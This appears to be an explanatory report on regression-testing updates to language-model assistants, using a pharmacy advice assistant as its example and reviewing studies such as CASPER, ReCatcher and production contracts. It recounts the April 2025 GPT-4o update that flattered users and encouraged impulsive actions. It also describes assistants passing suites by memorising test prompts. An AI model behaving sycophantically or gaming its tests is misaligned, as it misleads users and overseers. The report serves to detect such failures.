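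CASPER first runs the old version of the agent on all 500 problems. It records whether each fix worked and measures ten aspects of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of its steps spent on testing. A search program then tries many ways of dividing the problems into slices of 5 to 19. It favours slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed.

After an update, CASPER runs the new version on one to four problems from each slice. With 52 slices, that means 52 to 208 runs instead of 500. A classifier trained on other updates then predicts whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same, based on the change in its failure rate and the share of its problems sampled. CASPER ranks the slices, with those predicted to be worse at the top.

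| Update | Problems solved, before and after | Slices that became worse | Share of these the classifier detected | Ranking improvement over random order, four runs per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 80% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 66% | 46% |
| First change to the agent's instructions | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% | 43% |
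| Second change to the agent's instructions | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% | 44% |

The last column compares how quickly a tester going down the list would find the slices that got worse. With only one run per slice, the improvement ranged from 8% to 34%.

Three of the four updates raised the overall score but made at least seven slices worse. Testing a sample from each slice found most of the worsened slices, which is useful when a full run is impractical. But the classifier missed between 12% and 34% of the worsened slices, and it did worst on the update within one model family, which is probably the most common kind.

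The ranking figures also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Muse and colleagues report the best of 12 versions for each update. On the Claude update with three runs per slice, the worst version ranked slices worse than random order. They also count a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, even by one failure.

The old assistant passes every case in a suite of corrected failures, so the pharmacists couldn't form slices by past success. They would have to group cases by rule, drug or type of question instead. They should also run the slices for their most serious rules every time, whatever the ranking, because a method that misses 12% of worsened slices is not safe enough to use for deciding which of these to skip.

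### Can a team predict which cases will fail?

A more precise approach would predict individual negative flips and concentrate the runs on those cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with open models of seven to nine billion parameters, judging correctness with answer keys and unit tests. They compared several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and likelihood drift, which is how much more probable that answer is under the new model than under the old one.

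Sheng and Lu measured each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a case that didn't flip, so guessing scores 0.5. Among cases the old model had got right, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on a large set of multiple-choice questions, and between 0.61 and 0.81 on programming problems. Likelihood drift and related measures most often added information on code and harder maths, but whether they helped depended on the update. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one, and they found none that worked best everywhere. The smaller programming set had few flips per update, so its scores are imprecise.

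Confidence was much less useful when nobody knew which cases the old model had got right. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, which makes it a poor guide to a new patient's question. The higher scores are more relevant to a regression suite because the team knows that the old assistant passed, although advice in prose is probably more like code than multiple choice.

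Testing only the cases on which the old model was unsure would miss many flips. On the programming problems, the old model's low confidence predicted flips weakly and inconsistently, with scores between 0.44 and 0.70. In the toxicity study, the model gave the same classification in all 20 repeated runs for 63.8% of the lost answers.

### Separate rules for separate failures

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows why a suite should report each kind of failure separately. It compares two models by having each write ten Python solutions to every task. Unit tests check whether the code works, other programs look for faults such as syntax errors and missing imports, and a timer measures speed.

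After fine-tuning on exercises in another programming language, Kotlin, CodeLlama produced about two fewer incorrect programs per 100 tasks but about 13 more syntax errors per 100. A team that checked only correctness would have approved the update. The results also depended on the choice of tasks. After a change from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the share of incorrect programs fell by 4 percentage points on short algorithmic problems but rose by 12 points on more realistic tasks. On the realistic tasks, cases of code with missing imports also rose by about 52 per 100 tasks.

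Abbassi and colleagues also tested ReCatcher's accuracy. They report that it evaluated correctness and speed more accurately and consistently than language-model judges did for CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version. This is encouraging for rules that a program can check, but there is no unit test for the pharmacists' rule.

A team that finds a slice has become worse must still decide whether to release the update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that the team write down in advance how it will decide. A "production contract" lists what the model must do and how often. The team groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and a "compatibility gate" blocks the update pending review if any group misses its threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, follow the required format every time,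 and commit no security violations.

The proposal also covers unannounced changes. A team that rents its model from another company may find that the model behaves differently under the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without changing its interface, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests. The medicines team should therefore run its suite on a schedule as well as before each planned update.

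The trial of these contracts was very small. The researchers gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the public website, with three to five runs of each, and did much of the checking by hand. They saw several changes between models, mostly in tasks that required an exact output format. In one case, a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next day, which they interpret as a possible silent change by the provider.

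Chance could also explain that result. If the model had failed the encoding test in 20% of its answers on both days, it would still have had a 33% chance of passing all five runs on the first day. Passing a "no violations" threshold is also weak evidence with so few runs, because five clean runs are compatible with a violation rate as high as 45%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough. Their trial shows that contracts can expose changes, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

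*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends something similar for regulated products. The framework lists six kinds of risk, including harmful or out-of-scope advice and instability after an update, with tests for each. Zhou drew it from earlier literature and experience with an assistant in clinical research software. It is a reasonable checklist for the medicines team, but like the contracts, it is a recommended practice without a measured detection rate.

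### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A gate can only enforce the rules written into it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went wrong because a test was missing. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

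The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

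Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts looked generally good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. Employees who specialise in model behaviour also tested the model by talking to it. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

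OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company did not yet require a test for any of these problems before launch. When the update had good metrics but made a few testers uneasy, OpenAI chose to release it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

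OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

The episode shows how much a broad set of evaluations can miss when none of them tests for the relevant failure. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in place, so the episode provides no evidence about how well one would have worked. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against this failure because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both.

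OpenAI wrote about this release because it failed, and its account leaves out how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so the case doesn't show that testers' instincts should always overrule the numbers. For the medicines team, a sensible response to a pharmacist's unease would be to delay the update, find out what is bothering her, and write a test for it.

### How a suite becomes less useful

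Even a suite with the right cases loses value over time, most directly because of training. The team may well train each new version on the pharmacists' corrections, as suggested earlier, and then test it on the same prompts. The assistant can then pass by learning the right replies to those particular prompts.

Suppose, after such training, the assistant breaks the rule in 0.1% of its answers to the familiar prompts and 1% of its answers to other wordings. A test of 300 runs has a 26% chance of producing at least one violation if it uses the familiar prompts, and a 95% chance if it uses new wordings.

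The remedy is to keep some variants out of training. For each confirmed violation, the pharmacists could write 20 versions of the question, use ten for training and reserve ten for testing. The versions should differ in substance as well as phrasing. For example, the patient might remember the missed tablet at noon instead of at night, or her daughter might be asking for her. The team should also keep some violations out of training entirely, because ten variants of a question the assistant has trained on still closely resemble it. If the assistant does much better on the trained versions than on the reserved ones, it has probably memorised the wording.

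Repeated use can also make a suite less reliable, even if its cases never enter the training data. Suppose the developers prepare ten candidate updates, and all ten advise a double dose in 0.5% of answers. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 600 runs without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the team releases whichever candidate passes, it may be releasing one that passed only by luck. A final test on cases that weren't used in the selection guards against this.

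Meanwhile, people start using the assistant differently. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Patients might start sending photographs of their pill boxes or asking about newly approved drugs. Medical guidance also changes, which may make a test's pass criterion wrong.

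Reworded versions of old cases can't cover such changes, so the suite needs new cases from experts. Every few months, the pharmacists could label a random sample of recent conversations and add any new kind of violation they find. This review is also the team's best chance of noticing a problem that no written rule covers.

The team shouldn't delete an old case just because the assistant has passed it for a long time. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied generated code and found that one type of security weakness almost disappeared in one Gemini release and came back in a later one. The team can run old cases less often, or put them in the same slice as similar ones, with little downside.

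If the team replaces the grader between two tests, a rise in violations might come from the new grader rather than the new assistant. The team can easily check this if it has stored the old assistant's answers, because the new grader can judge both sets. With stored answers, the team can still make this comparison if a provider withdraws the old model. Four of the five models in the toxicity study already had a retirement date when Ma and colleagues wrote about them.

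### Testing the suite itself

The surest way to measure how well a test suite works is to plant failures and count how many it detects. Software engineers do this with mutation testing, in which they put faults into a program and check whether its tests detect them. Chishti and colleagues point out that testers of language models lack comparable methods for judging how much a suite covers.

None of the studies described here planted expert-labelled violations in an updated model and counted how many a regression suite found. *COMPLIBENCH*'s simulated dialogues did contain planted violations, but Yang and colleagues used them to test graders. CASPER has the clearest detection rates, which are for real updates to a coding agent, with labels from unit tests. Held-out variants, fresh expert cases and written thresholds are sensible precautions, but these studies don't show how many returning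 violations those precautions would catch.

The medicines team could measure this for its own suite by using the assistant from before the pharmacists' corrections, which has a known failure. Suppose the old version advises a double dose in 5% of its answers to the test prompts, and the corrected version almost never does. If the team replaces a random tenth of 600 answers from the corrected version with answers from the old one, the violation rate will be about 0.5%. It can repeat this 100 times, drawing new answers each time, and count how often the suite raises an alarm. A grader that recognises every violation should produce about 95 alarms, and one that misses half should produce about 78.

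This exercise reuses the old assistant's wording, and a new base model might give the same bad advice in different words. The pharmacists could therefore add violations written by other models or by themselves, and count those separately. If the suite detects the old assistant's answers but misses most of the others, the grader has probably learned to recognise one model's phrasing.
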